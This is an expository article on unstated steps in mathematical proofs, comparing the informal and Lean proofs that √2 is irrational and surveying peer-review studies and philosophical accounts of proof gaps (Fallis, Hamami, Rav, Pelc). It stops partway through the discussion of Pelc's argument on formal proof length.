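# Unstated steps in proofs: informal proof, machine-checked proof and the standard for safety cases

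## What are informal proofs, formal proofs and unstated steps?

A mathematical proof establishes a statement by deriving it from statements that mathematicians already accept. The proofs in journals and textbooks are informal proofs, which mix ordinary language with symbols and leave some steps to the reader. A formal proof is a derivation in a fixed artificial language, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. An axiom is a starting statement that needs no proof. A rule of inference allows a new line when earlier lines have a certain form. The most familiar rule allows the line "Q" after the lines "P" and "if P, then Q".

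Checking a formal proof takes no insight into its subject, because the permitted steps form a fixed list. Harrison (2008) notes that the language of a formal proof usually allows a purely mechanical check. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, carry out this check. A person writes a proof in the program's language, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks each step.

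Few published proofs are formal, but machine-checked ones have begun to appear in large numbers. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 articles claiming new mathematical results, many with Lean files attached. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), objected that OpenAI presented the problems as solved before other mathematicians could examine the solutions. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he regards that belief as close to an appeal to authority. A much older and smaller theorem can show how an article and a Lean file differ.

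### The square root of 2 on paper

The theorem is that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk chose this theorem to compare seventeen proof assistants in *The Seventeen Provers of the World* because it is one of two standard examples for showing outsiders what a proof is. The usual argument takes a few lines.

> Suppose that √2 = n/m, where n/m is a fraction in lowest terms. Squaring gives n² = 2m², so n² is even, and therefore n is even. Write n = 2k. Then 4k² = 2m², so m² = 2k², and m is even too. But then n/m was not in lowest terms, a contradiction.

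Most people who remember some school algebra will find this convincing. It nevertheless leaves out at least three things on which the conclusion depends:

1. A fraction in lowest terms exists. "Lowest terms" means that no whole number greater than 1 divides both n and m. The argument begins by choosing such a fraction, without showing that every fraction is equal to one.
2. An even square has an even root. The argument passes from "n² is even" to "n is even" and gives no reason.
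3. A common factor of 2 contradicts lowest terms. This follows from the definition, given that 2 is greater than 1, but the argument does not spell it out.

How much of this an author writes down depends on the audience. Wiedijk's *Ten Formal Proof Sketches* reprints the version in Hardy and Wright's number theory textbook, which has "and therefore a is even" with no explanation (their a is the n above). The mathematics magazine Plus tells readers they can check for themselves that the square of an odd number is odd. *What does a formal proof look like?*, from Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on verified software, gives the same fact in brackets as the reason that n is even. None of the three includes the short calculation behind this fact. An odd number has the form 2j + 1, and its square is 2(2j² + 2j) + 1, which is also odd. So if n² is even, n cannot be odd.

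Supplying a missing step often exposes a smaller one. A model answer from the University of Sheffield proves separately that every fraction can be written in lowest terms. It takes a fraction c/d, lets h be the highest common factor of c and d, and divides both by h to get a and b. It then states that a and b have no common factor, again without giving a reason. The reason is that if some number e greater than 1 divided both a and b, then e × h would be a common factor of c and d larger than h, which is impossible. A reader could still ask why e × h divides c, and in an informal proof the author decides when to stop explaining such steps.

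A formal proof must justify every step down to the axioms, which lengthens even Hardy and Wright's argument. Wiedijk typed that argument almost word for word into Mizar, an older proof assistant, and printed the result with the program's eight error marks, which appear on nearly every line after the opening assumption. His complete version, with a justification at each of those places, runs to about thirty lines. A human reader would hardly notice that some of the additions were missing, for instance that the denominator is not zero and therefore its square is not zero either.

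### The same proof in Lean

*My First Lean 4 Proof the Irrationality of Sqrt 2* (2026), a blog post written as a learning exercise, contains a Lean version that follows the paper argument closely. The lines below keep its steps and its library theorems but use plainer names and a slightly shorter layout, and a few lines of algebra are missing where the comment stands:

```lean
lemma even_root {a : ℕ} (square_even : 2 ∣ a ^ 2) : 2 ∣ a :=
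  Nat.Prime.dvd_of_dvd_pow Nat.prime_two square_even

theorem no_such_fraction : ¬ ∃ n m : ℕ, n ^ 2 = 2 * m ^ 2 ∧ Nat.Coprime m n := by
  rintro ⟨n, m, squares, lowest⟩
  have n_even : 2 ∣ n := even_root ⟨m ^ 2, squares⟩
  -- algebra cut here: it proves m_square_even, that 2 divides m ^ 2
  have m_even : 2 ∣ m := even_root m_square_even
  exact Nat.not_coprime_of_dvd_of_dvd (by norm_num) m_even n_even lowest
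```

In Lean, the upright bar means "divides", so `2 ∣ n` means that n is even. ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. `Nat.Coprime m n` means that m and n have no common factor greater than 1. The theorem is therefore that no coprime natural numbers m and n satisfy n² = 2m². Each line that begins with `have` introduces a new fact, with its justification after `:=`.

The first two lines now prove the step from an even square to an even root as a separate lemma. The proof uses a theorem from Mathlib, the shared, human-reviewed library of mathematics for Lean, that if a prime number divides a power of n, it divides n. It also uses `Nat.prime_two`, the library fact that 2 is prime. This reason is different from the one about odd squares, and it shows that the step depends on a property of primes. *Elementary Number Theory*, a Lean community textbook chapter that works through the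 same example, traces the step to the fact that a prime which divides a product of natural numbers must divide one of the factors.

The last line contains the contradiction between m and n sharing a factor of 2 and the fraction being in lowest terms. It uses the Mathlib theorem `Nat.not_coprime_of_dvd_of_dvd`, by which two numbers are not coprime if a number greater than 1 divides both. Using the theorem requires proofs that 2 divides m, that 2 divides n and that 2 is greater than 1. The command `norm_num` proves the last of these.

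This file does not prove that lowest terms exist. The theorem instead assumes that m and n are coprime. Lean has therefore checked a fact about pairs of coprime natural numbers, and the statement contains neither √2 nor a fraction. Mathlib defines an irrational number as a real number that is not equal to any rational number. To conclude that √2 is irrational in this sense, somebody still has to prove that every rational number can be written in lowest terms, and that for √2 the numerator and denominator can be natural numbers rather than just integers. The Lean community's chapter calls the step from integers to natural numbers "mathematically obvious" but adds that proving it formally takes some effort. Several contributors to Wiedijk's collection of seventeen stopped at a similar point because their systems had no real numbers. The Isabelle proof that Trustworthy Systems reproduces does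 start with the square root itself, and it gets a fraction in lowest terms from a single named rule in Isabelle's library.

Every library theorem used in the Lean file has its own proof in Mathlib, which rests on further theorems and finally on axioms. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and here it lists three, all standard in Lean. Mathlib also contains a ready-made theorem that √2 is irrational. Its proof is one line long, but that line draws on about a hundred lines of supporting lemmas, according to the personal web page *Convoluted Proof*. So what a person types into a proof assistant can be as terse as a textbook proof. Commands such as `norm_num` and `linarith` (which handles simple arithmetic with equations and inequalities) also save the author from writing out small steps. Nobody needs to produce those steps for a proof on paper, but Lean has to find them and put them into a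 complete proof before its kernel can accept the theorem.

The blog post tests this by deleting the lines that show m to be even. Lean rejected the file, with an error where the final line uses that fact. A reader of the paper version would probably have filled the same gap by noticing that the argument for n also works for m. Lean does allow an author to leave a step open on purpose by typing `sorry` in place of a proof. The file still compiles, but with a warning. The Lean community's chapter sets the √2 proof as an exercise in this form, with five steps marked `sorry` for the student to fill in.

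### Gaps, harmless and otherwise

A gap is a place in a proof where the author has not stated, or nobody has checked, a step that the conclusion needs. The step may still be true. Mathematicians often use the word more narrowly, to mean a fault, and that narrower sense is hard to define in terms of formal proof. Hamami tries several definitions in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*. If a gap is any inference for which the author has not provided a formal derivation, then nearly every published proof is full of gaps, including those that mathematicians consider complete. Another definition, which limits gaps to inferences for which no formal derivation can exist, counts too few. For example, the prime number theorem, a deep result about how primes become less frequent among larger numbers, has a formal proof in Isabelle. Under this definition, a proof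 that listed the axioms and then simply concluded "therefore the prime number theorem" would have no gaps.

How far a reader can trust the proof depends on why the step is missing. Suppose an author tries to extend the √2 argument to other numbers d by writing, for each, "d divides n², and therefore d divides n".

When d = 2, this is the familiar step, and any reader who doubts it can write out the reason in one line. Friedman adopts the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a deduction is a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who concedes only when compelled. On this view, an author omits the reason for d = 2 because no likely reader would be skeptical enough to demand it.

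With d = 6 the sentence is still true, but the reasons given so far do not cover it, because 6 is not prime and the calculation with odd squares does not settle this case. If 6 divides n², then 2 and 3 both divide n², so both divide n, and therefore 6 divides n. An author who merely copied the sentence from the case d = 2 never worked through this argument, and reached the true conclusion that √6 is irrational by luck.

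With d = 4 the sentence is false. If n = 2, then 4 divides n² = 4 but does not divide n. The rest of the argument is unchanged and leads to the conclusion that √4 is irrational, although √4 is 2. The error is easy to notice here because the conclusion is obviously false. In research, the author usually does not know in advance whether the conclusion is true, so cannot rely on it to reveal an error.

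The printed words are the same in all three cases, so a reader can tell the cases apart only by trying to supply the reason. In 2003 the philosopher Don Fallis drew a closely related distinction among gaps. *Formal vs informal proof*, a set of course notes from Trinity College Dublin, describes the same hazard in general terms, as intuition that is often correct but only on a particular interpretation of the words.

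A proof assistant would reject the step for both 6 and 4, because the library theorem behind it requires a proof that d is prime. The author could not learn from the rejection which of the two sentences is false. A screenshot in Friedman's essay shows a similar case, a Lean proof about √2 in which the program has underlined in red the line meant to establish that the numerator and denominator are coprime. The claim is true, but Lean had not accepted the justification offered for it. Rejection therefore shows only that a step still lacks an acceptable justification, not that the step is wrong.

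Leaving out steps raises two questions. The first is whether it weakens the case for a theorem. In his foreword to Wiedijk's collection, the logician Dana Scott asked "How much detail is needed?" and observed that the systems in it reflect several different answers. For informal proofs, the answer is partly empirical, because it depends on how often authors and readers pass over a step as if it were d = 2 when it is actually d = 4, and on how likely someone is to notice.

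The other question is whether arguments outside mathematics may leave steps out on the same terms as proofs do. The example here is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases also leave steps unstated, such as the assumption that test conditions resemble the conditions of use. A reader who doubts that assumption needs evidence about the world, whereas one who doubts that an even square has an even root can prove it with one line of algebra.

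## Which steps do mathematicians leave out, and who judges the omission?

An author who writes "d divides n², and therefore d divides n" may have the reason in mind, may never have looked for one, or may be wrong. *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (Fallis, 2003) sorts gaps by what the author has in mind and what they have checked. The classification relies on the notion of a basic mathematical inference, a step that mathematicians accept in a proof without further argument.

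### Fallis's kinds of gap

An author leaves an enthymematic gap when they have a full sequence of statements in mind but don't write all of it down. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise.) For example, someone might know the calculation with odd squares but omit it from the √2 proof. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) cites a case from research, where the mathematician Hirzebruch's original notes were much fuller than the article he published from them.

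An author leaves an untraversed gap by not trying to verify directly that each statement follows from earlier ones by basic inferences. The person who copied the sentence about d from the case d = 2 to the case d = 6 left such a gap, although the sentence is true. Mathematicians do the same on a larger scale when they use a published theorem without working through its proof. Geist and colleagues quote Thomas Hales, who wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough for him to cite a theorem of Almgren's. The preprint runs to 1,728 pages, and Hales would have been glad to get through the proof in a year.

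An inferential gap occurs when the sequence of steps the author has in mind is not a proof. The argument that √4 is irrational contains one. If its author never checked the step, the gap is also untraversed, but an author can check a step carefully and still misjudge it.

Fallis also described universally untraversed gaps, which no member of the mathematical community has crossed. The step for d = 6 would become one if the author copied it and every later reader found it too plausible to check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, Fallis thinks that such gaps are not unusual and that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs containing them. The same entry gives likely examples. When researchers checked proofs of the four color theorem and the Jordan curve theorem with proof assistants, they found a number of gaps and then filled them.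 (The Jordan curve theorem states that a closed curve which does not cross itself divides the plane into exactly two regions.)

Hamami adds a kind of gap that appears when standards change. Euclid read some facts off his diagrams, and mathematicians accepted this as sound reasoning for two thousand years. They now count those steps as gaps, although Euclid hid nothing and checked everything that the standards of his time required. Whether an inference counts as basic therefore depends on the community.

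Fallis's distinctions depend on what the author thought and did. These are not shown in the printed text, so someone other than the author has to judge the omission.

### Why authors omit steps on purpose

Mathematicians write proofs for one another, and a reader could not take in a proof that contained every step. The sociologist Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, treats leaving out routine steps as a normal part of communicating a proof. Hamami calls an omission that readers can easily fill from shared knowledge an enthymematic gap, and argues that such gaps draw attention to what is new. In one report that Greiffenhagen collected, the referee asked for fewer details because lengthy parts made the paper hard to read and one of its authors had already explained many of the methods elsewhere.

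Deciding which steps are routine is harder. Greiffenhagen repeats a joke by the mathematician Boas about what three colleagues mean by "obvious". If Bohnenblust says something is obvious, it is. If Bochner says so, you can work it out in half an hour. If von Neumann says so, you can prove it in three months, provided you are a genius.

New researchers have to learn how much detail to include. In *Mathematicians writing for mathematicians*, Sørensen, Andersen and Johansen followed a new PhD student and his co-author through two years of revisions to the student's very detailed first draft. The student knew the subject and presented it well, but had never written a research paper for mathematicians. A main purpose of the revisions was to fit the paper to its intended readers.

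Greiffenhagen's interviewees worried about steps that an author finds obvious and therefore never examines. None of them suggested that authors deliberately skip steps they doubt. An error that survives until submission is likely to be in an unexamined step, because the author would have corrected it anywhere else.

### How referees read a proof

Before a journal publishes a paper containing a proof, an editor normally sends it to a referee, a mathematician from the same field who reports on whether the paper is correct and worth publishing. Mathematics journals often use only one referee. At the most prestigious journals, the editor first asks several people, often senior, for a quick opinion on the paper's importance, and then asks someone else, often younger, to check the proofs.

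Greiffenhagen carried out the largest study of this process. He interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers. Interviewees also gave him 120 quick opinions, 100 technical reports and 50 emails. He had no access to any journal's archive, so he saw only the documents that people were willing to share. His interviewees talked mostly about highly ranked journals.

Many of the mathematicians interviewed said they first look for the outline of a paper's argument rather than check it line by line. They move past steps they can see how to do and spend their time on those they would not know how to carry out. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because he had thought about the problem before and knew where the difficulty had to be. Another had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and "simply believed the second part because it was very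 plausible". Referees slow down when a result looks too strong or a method too weak for its purpose. They also slow down when the level of detail suddenly changes, so leaving out a step can itself prompt a check.

Line Andersen had earlier heard much the same in interviews with seven mathematicians. D'Alessandro relates in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* that her referees compared each intermediate result with what they already knew and asked whether the author's tools could plausibly prove it. They usually read line by line only the parts that surprised them or made them suspicious. But Greiffenhagen reports that the 54 mathematicians Mejia-Ramos and Weber surveyed differed over whether to check every detail and whether to trust certain authors.

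Editors also disagree about how much checking they want from referees. In March 2009 Geist and colleagues wrote to 27 editors, nine each from journals they judged top, middle and lower rank, and 13 replied. Of the eleven who answered the question about checking, six wanted the referee to check all proofs in detail, five wanted only some checked, and nobody chose "none". One of the six added that he was happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. These were the impressions of a few editors, and nobody had counted the errors that referees missed.

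D'Alessandro cites the same survey as evidence that editors rate a referee's judgment of novelty (4.7 out of 5) above the checking of correctness (4.5). With 13 respondents, that difference is too small to support a ranking, and a score of 4.5 shows that editors care a great deal about correctness.

Apart from the documents Greiffenhagen collected, this evidence consists of mathematicians' accounts of their own habits. These mathematicians agree that most referees do not check everything. Referees concentrate on the hard parts of a proof, so they have a fair chance of noticing an error there. A false step that resembles a familiar true one, like the step for d = 4, looks plausible and gets less attention, so they are more likely to miss it.

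Refereeing takes so long that referees have a practical reason to be selective. Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, but some had spent 50 hours on one, and one remembered refereeing a single paper for about six weeks. In the survey by Geist and colleagues, the time editors expected a referee to spend on correctness ranged from 5 to 80 hours, and many declined to give a figure because it depends so much on the paper.

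### The author's reputation

A referee in mathematics usually knows who wrote the paper. The American Mathematical Society tried to introduce anonymous submission in the 1970s but met passionate objections. It started again in 2022 with two of its journals. Under the usual system, referees read some authors' papers less closely than others. One editor in the survey by Geist and colleagues wrote that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known, since it is the author's concern to submit a correct paper. The same editor insisted on a full check of good results from lesser-known authors.

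Greiffenhagen's interviewees defended this as a sensible use of scarce time. One argued that refereeing would break down if referees checked every paper as closely as a new PhD's work. But they trusted an author's reputation only in areas where the author had done good work, and some referees read more carefully when a known expert moves into a new field. Reputation can also count against an author. In one quick opinion, the writer warned the editor that a possible referee's own papers had "many places that lack sufficient detail".

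An author's good track record is evidence that they worked out the steps the paper omits, which would make the gap what Fallis calls enthymematic rather than untraversed. It is weaker evidence that a particular difficult step is right. One editor said the harder cases are papers by very good mathematicians on technical subjects, where everyone believes the statements but the proof is wrong in some deep and subtle way. Later readers cannot correct for this because, as Geist and colleagues note, they do not know how thoroughly anyone checked a published paper.

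### When a referee cannot fill a gap

Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. According to Greiffenhagen, they much more often reach a step they cannot follow. They may not know whether the author left out something easy or made an error, or whether they overlooked something themselves. In one report he collected, the referee wrote, "The proof has a gap (see below); I don't know how serious it is." Another referee, reading a revision of a different paper, could no longer see why he had objected, because the cases he had questioned now seemed straightforward.

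The author then has to supply the step. Greiffenhagen retells the best-known example, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The referee Nick Katz frequently emailed Wiles questions, which Wiles answered easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the flaw when he attended Wiles's lectures on the proof, and found it only when he had to be convinced of each step.

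Many authors can fill the gap by writing the argument out more carefully. Sometimes the new material forces changes elsewhere in the paper and creates new problems, and some authors withdraw. Referees also lose patience, and one interviewee recalled an editor whose journal would drop a paper after "three strikes" if the referee still could not tell whether it was true. This puts the burden on the author. Geist and colleagues describe rejection as the default in mathematics, so a referee has to give reasons for accepting a paper. The journal's refusal does not mean that the step is false, and neither does a rejection by Lean.

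Occasionally, readers doubt a proof but cannot find a mistake in it. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks with a colleague on such a paper. An editor who had asked for quick opinions on another paper received no replies. Someone at a party told the editor that people in the field had not replied because they doubted the result but had not found an error.

It is less clear how often mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is acceptable. D'Alessandro cites Weber and Czocher (2019), who showed that some mathematicians apply stricter standards than others and that mathematicians disagree about proofs by picture. He still thinks that mathematicians almost never disagree about proofs in mainstream research journals. Greiffenhagen's stalemates do not contradict this, because they concern papers still under review. But if one referee has read a published paper selectively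 and few others have read it, the absence of disagreement is only weak evidence that its steps are sound.

Geist and colleagues tried to measure agreement between referees at conferences, which assign several referees to each paper. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.78 at the only purely mathematical conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 at seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where most main results are also theorems. Comparable data from neuroscience and information science averaged 0.13. These scores measure agreement on whether to accept a paper, which depends on how interesting the referees find it as well as whether they think it is correct.

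### Transferable proofs and proofs that need fixing

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed in 2009 that an acceptable proof must be transferable, meaning that its text and a typical expert's prior knowledge are enough to convince that expert. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell explain in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* that this lets a reader judge the proof from what is on the page, without relying on the testimony or authority of the author or anyone else.

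Easwaran used this condition to explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs, even very reliable ones. For example, one test of whether a large number is prime uses calculations with randomly chosen smaller numbers. If the large number is not prime, each random choice has at least a 3 in 4 chance of revealing this, so the chance that twenty independent choices all fail to reveal it is at most 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. If the author printed the twenty choices, a reader could repeat every calculation but could not check that the choices were random. An author who had picked twenty favorable numbers could print a similar list, so the reader has to take the author's word that the choices were random.

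An ordinary proof can omit steps and still be transferable if experts can see what is missing and remain convinced. D'Alessandro calls such gaps benign. Filling one may take considerable effort, but the reader knows what to prove and needs little creativity to prove it.

Easwaran later proposed a second condition, convertibility, which also limits what an author may omit. If someone found a counterexample to the theorem, they should be able to use it to find the step that fails. The false proof about √4 passes this test because √4 = 2/1, and substituting n = 2 and m = 1 shows that the error is the step from "4 divides n²" to "4 divides n". An author who replaced the argument with "the proof is as for √2" would make that step harder to find.

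Habgood-Coote and Tanswell observed that mathematicians accept some proofs that contain real mistakes, provided that experts can correct them without developing significant new mathematics. Their main example is the classification of finite simple groups. To take a simpler case, suppose an author tries to prove that √12 is irrational by arguing that if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n. This is false, since 12 divides 36 but not 6. But the theorem is true, and the argument works if the author uses the prime factor 3 instead of 12. No such correction can repair the proof about √4, because its conclusion is false.

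D'Alessandro argues that fixable mistakes conflict with transferability. He calls a proof broken if it contains an error that invalidates the argument as stated and whose repair would not be routine and immediately obvious to a typical expert. (The √12 error is too easy to count.) He then shows that the following claims cannot all be true:

1. Mathematicians accept some proofs that are broken but fixable.
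2. A broken proof contains an error that takes real work to find and repair.
3. If a reader has to do that work, the text and the reader's prior knowledge are not enough, so the proof is not transferable.
4. Mathematicians accept only transferable proofs.

The second claim follows from the definition. D'Alessandro supports the first with the example of Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces. Perelman's papers contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Other mathematicians repaired them using Perelman's methods, and he received credit for the theorem.

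One could try to reject the third claim by treating mistakes as a kind of gap that readers fill. D'Alessandro replies that a benign gap shows the reader what is missing, whereas with a mistake the reader must notice an error that the author missed and then search for a repair that may not exist. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell suggest asking whether a proof would convince a community of experts rather than one person. This helps with proofs too long for one person to read, but D'Alessandro objects that it does not help with mistakes, because an argument with a false step remains wrong however many people read it.

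D'Alessandro therefore gives up the fourth claim. On his account, an acceptable proof must be corrigible, meaning that it is correct in outline and the community could repair its errors with existing methods. Requiring a correct outline excludes cases that fixability alone would admit. For example, a student who half remembers a textbook proof in an exam might write a few confused lines that any teacher could correct but no journal would publish. D'Alessandro still requires that a competent reader be able, in principle, to check every step, which is the part of transferability that rules out probabilistic proofs.

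D'Alessandro also relies on the refereeing studies, but they support a narrower conclusion than his. They show that mathematicians accept papers knowing that an error may remain somewhere, not that referees let an error pass once they have found it. Greiffenhagen's referees asked authors to repair even steps that the referees merely could not follow. Perelman's proof and the classification are better evidence that mathematicians tolerate known mistakes. But many experts had reasons to repair those famous results, and an ordinary paper may never attract that attention.

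D'Alessandro defends the present standard partly because a full check of every paper would lengthen the time from submission to acceptance. In 2020 the median already exceeded a year and a half at several leading journals. He adds that later users re-examine the results that matter most. How well this works depends on how often accepted proofs turn out to be wrong.

### The conditions for tolerating a gap

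Mathematicians tolerate a gap most readily when experts can fill it, so whether a gap is acceptable depends on the readers as well as the text. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that for some papers perhaps five people in the world could read through all the details. If those five are unavailable, a step they would find easy may go unchecked. Editors face a related problem when a paper combines methods from several subfields, and they respond by choosing referees from each.

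The people who fill the gap must also judge the proof independently of the author. Editors are relaxed about personal connections, and some would accept a technical referee whom the author had suggested, because they see correctness as close to objective. They would not accept that referee's opinion of the paper's importance. A reader's judgment is independent if they have worked through the argument themselves. A referee who skips a proof because its author is famous does not provide this check, even if the two have never met. Readers who later use the theorem may provide it instead, and Greiffenhagen found that mathematicians typically discover published mistakes this way, often in their own papers.

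Finally, the author must answer questions about the proof and be ready to supply any omitted step when the referee asks. All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees held the author mainly responsible for correctness. One put the author's share at 100% and the referee's at a further 85%. Another had heard junior mathematicians say they were waiting for a journal to accept a result before relying on it themselves, and objected that nobody else could vouch for a result if its author would not. The author's responsibility continues after publication, when a mistake can seriously damage their reputation.

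## Is an informal proof valid only because a formal one could be written?

When a referee questions a step in a proof, the author answers with smaller steps, which the referee could question in turn. On the standard view, this exchange could continue for any correct proof until every step followed from axioms by a fixed rule. The view is usually stated as the claim that an informal proof is correct if and only if someone could turn it into a formal proof, even if nobody does. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls the view almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians, although philosophers have criticized it since at least the 1990s.

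### From Mac Lane to Avigad

Hamami traces the idea to the 1934 dissertation of the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane. Mac Lane noticed that long stretches of a formal proof are routine. He described twenty to twenty-five kinds of routine step, such as substituting a definition or applying a cited theorem in the only possible way, and specified the elementary steps each kind abbreviates. In 1986 he described an ordinary proof as a sketch detailed enough to allow a "routine translation" into a formal proof.

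Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who published under a single name, spread the same idea through its textbooks. It began its treatise with a formal language but found that even the smallest proof in set theory would need several hundred signs, so it introduced 63 derived rules as abbreviations and soon returned to ordinary mathematical prose. By this standard, an author may leave out a step when a mathematician knows from experience that writing it out formally would take only patience.

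In 2004 the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed a looser connection, the derivation-indicator view, where "derivation" means a formal proof. He argued that an informal proof indicates that a formal one exists but need not be a shortened copy of it. He used this to explain why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are correct. On this view, an omitted step does no harm as long as the rest of the text still indicates a formal proof.

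In this first form, the view did not explain how a text can indicate something that neither its author nor its readers have seen. Azzouni accepted that a mathematician can know a theorem without being able to produce a formal proof of it, so something else must convince the reader. By 2013 he had proposed that mathematicians use "inference packages", bundles of reasoning applied as a unit that may have no formal description. In 2017 he suggested that these packages are partly algorithmic. He still treated the formal proof as the public standard of correctness, but he now used the packages to explain why a reader accepts a step.

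The logician Jeremy Avigad asks less of the informal text than Mac Lane did. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) quote him as saying that a correct proof can become a formal one "with enough work", and add that for him this work may include filling gaps and correcting errors. An author who omits a hard step, or gets a small one wrong, may therefore still meet his standard. Avigad also asks how readers who make mistakes could reliably tell that a long formal proof exists, which depends partly on how often they make them.

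### How a step unfolds

Hamami distinguishes how mathematicians judge a proof in practice from the condition a proof ought to meet, which is that a routine procedure could translate it into a formal proof. The short formulation conflates the two. To connect them, the standard view also requires that the procedure would succeed on any proof that a typical mathematician in the field could verify.

The √2 proof goes from "n² is even" to "n is even", and a reader who does not find this step obvious has to prove it. Hamami requires that the reader be able to do so in a reasonable time, using only methods that people in the field share. If a typical reader would need several days to prove a missing lemma, the omission is a defect even though the lemma is true.

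Suppose the reader finds the calculation with odd squares. She accepts each line at once because it fits a rule she learned earlier. Hamami models her training as a growing stock of such rules. She starts with basic rules of logic and some axioms that students accept without proof. When she derives a new result, she may add it as a rule, which the derivation justifies. Once she has proved that even squares have even roots, she can immediately infer "X is even" from "X² is even".

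The routine translation runs this training backward:

1. It replaces each step that was not obvious with the smaller steps the reader found. Here these are the lines of the calculation that squares an odd number 2j + 1.
2. It replaces each learned rule with its certificate, and repeats this until only the starting axioms and rules remain. Multiplying out (2j + 1)², for example, uses the distributive law, which has its own proof from the basic axioms for natural numbers. The process ends because the training had a finite number of stages.
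3. It replaces the starting axioms and rules with proofs in a chosen formal system. In set theory, for instance, the natural numbers are particular sets, and the basic facts about them are theorems.

The logician John Alan Robinson objected that formalizing a proof is often surprisingly difficult and takes considerable ingenuity. Hamami replies that "routine" here means algorithmic, and an algorithm can be very laborious to carry out. This is a good answer for the second and third stages, but it is less convincing for the first, in which the reader searches for a proof, because Hamami assumes that this search is algorithmic too.

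Hamami supports his account with an imaginary game in which a challenger may ask how a mathematician knows any premise of a proof, or why any step follows. The mathematician may answer only from what she knew when she declared the proof rigorous. If she had checked it properly, she can keep answering until only axioms and basic rules are left. Katz's emails to Wiles about Fermat's last theorem resembled this game, and there was one question Wiles could not answer. Hamami concedes that a different account of checking might explain the game equally well.

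He also concedes that his description of how mathematicians judge proofs is an empirical claim that needs evidence. The refereeing studies only partly support it. Many referees skip steps they can see how to do, as Hamami's account predicts. But the referee who believed half of a paper because it seemed plausible was not applying rules he had once derived. Neither is a reader who accepts "4 divides n², and therefore 4 divides n" because it resembles the step for 2. Nobody could have derived that rule, so it has no certificate. Hamami's thesis covers proofs that a typical mathematician could verify, so these cases do not refute it. But they show that a journal's acceptance of a paper is weaker evidence that a formal proof exists than a full verification would be.

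### Rav on method and meaning

In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav published the best-known attack on the standard view. It begins with a thought experiment about an oracle that can tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs. He argued that a formal proof loses much of this content because it is a sequence of symbols that obeys certain rules. A reader of an informal proof uses the meaning of the terms to see why one statement follows from another. If Rav is right, an omitted step is a defect only when someone who understands the subject cannot see why the conclusion follows.

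Defenders of the standard view can accept most of this. They can agree that a proof is valuable for the methods it teaches and still hold that its correctness depends on whether it could be formalized. Weatherall and Wolfson, who share many of Rav's concerns, allow that some versions of the standard view are compatible with their own arguments about the value of proofs.

The view would face a more serious problem if a step depended on meaning and had no formal counterpart. The philosopher Brendan Larvor pointed to Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which uses the fact that a number greater than 1 cannot divide both n and n + 1. This is a fact about numbers rather than logic. Hamami answers that it is a rule with a restricted scope, which a mathematician can derive and then reuse like any other rule. The objection needs an explanation of why relying on meaning prevents a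 step from being translated into a formal proof, and Hamami finds none in Robinson's version of the objection.

Larvor also complained that translation turns an argument into a different piece of reasoning. Hamami replies by comparing translation to compiling a computer program. The machine code is unlike what the programmer wrote, but it still has to do the same job. This reply defends the claim about correctness, but it does not answer Rav's criticism, because it does not show that a reader could learn as much from the formal version.

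Larvor also argues that if an informal proof is only a recipe for a formal one, it directly establishes that the formal proof exists. But that is itself a mathematical claim and seems to need its own proof, which leads to a regress. Hamami avoids the regress by having the mathematician first check the steps by familiar rules and then, if she holds the standard view, conclude that a formal proof exists. On this account, the existence of a formal proof is a condition that the informal proof meets, but it is not among the reader's reasons for accepting the informal proof.

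### Pelc on length

The computer scientist Andrzej Pelc thinks formal proofs would increase confidence in theorems if they were short enough. In *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014), he imagines journals that require a formal proof of at most 1,000 steps for every theorem. A program would check each proof, and an archive would give the theorem a number that later authors could cite as a single step. Readers could then rely on a result from an obscure paper without studying the paper. Pelc adds that this would increase confidence in the theorem but not necessarily in the published proof, which could be flawed even if the formal one were correct.

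His objection is that nobody knows whether formal proofs of deep theorems are short enough to check:

1. Let L be the number of steps in the shortest formal proof of a theorem in standard set theory. For Fermat's last theorem, Pelc observes, nobody has justified any upper limit on L.
2. Let M be the number of particles in the observable universe multiplied by the number of Planck times left before the universe can no longer process information. (The Planck time is about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, and Pelc takes it as the shortest time in which anything observable can happen.) No machine could ever check a proof with more than M steps, even if it used every particle.
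3. A formal proof can add to our confidence only if we have reason to think that L is no greater than M.
4. For Fermat's last theorem we have no such reason, so its supposed formal proof adds nothing.

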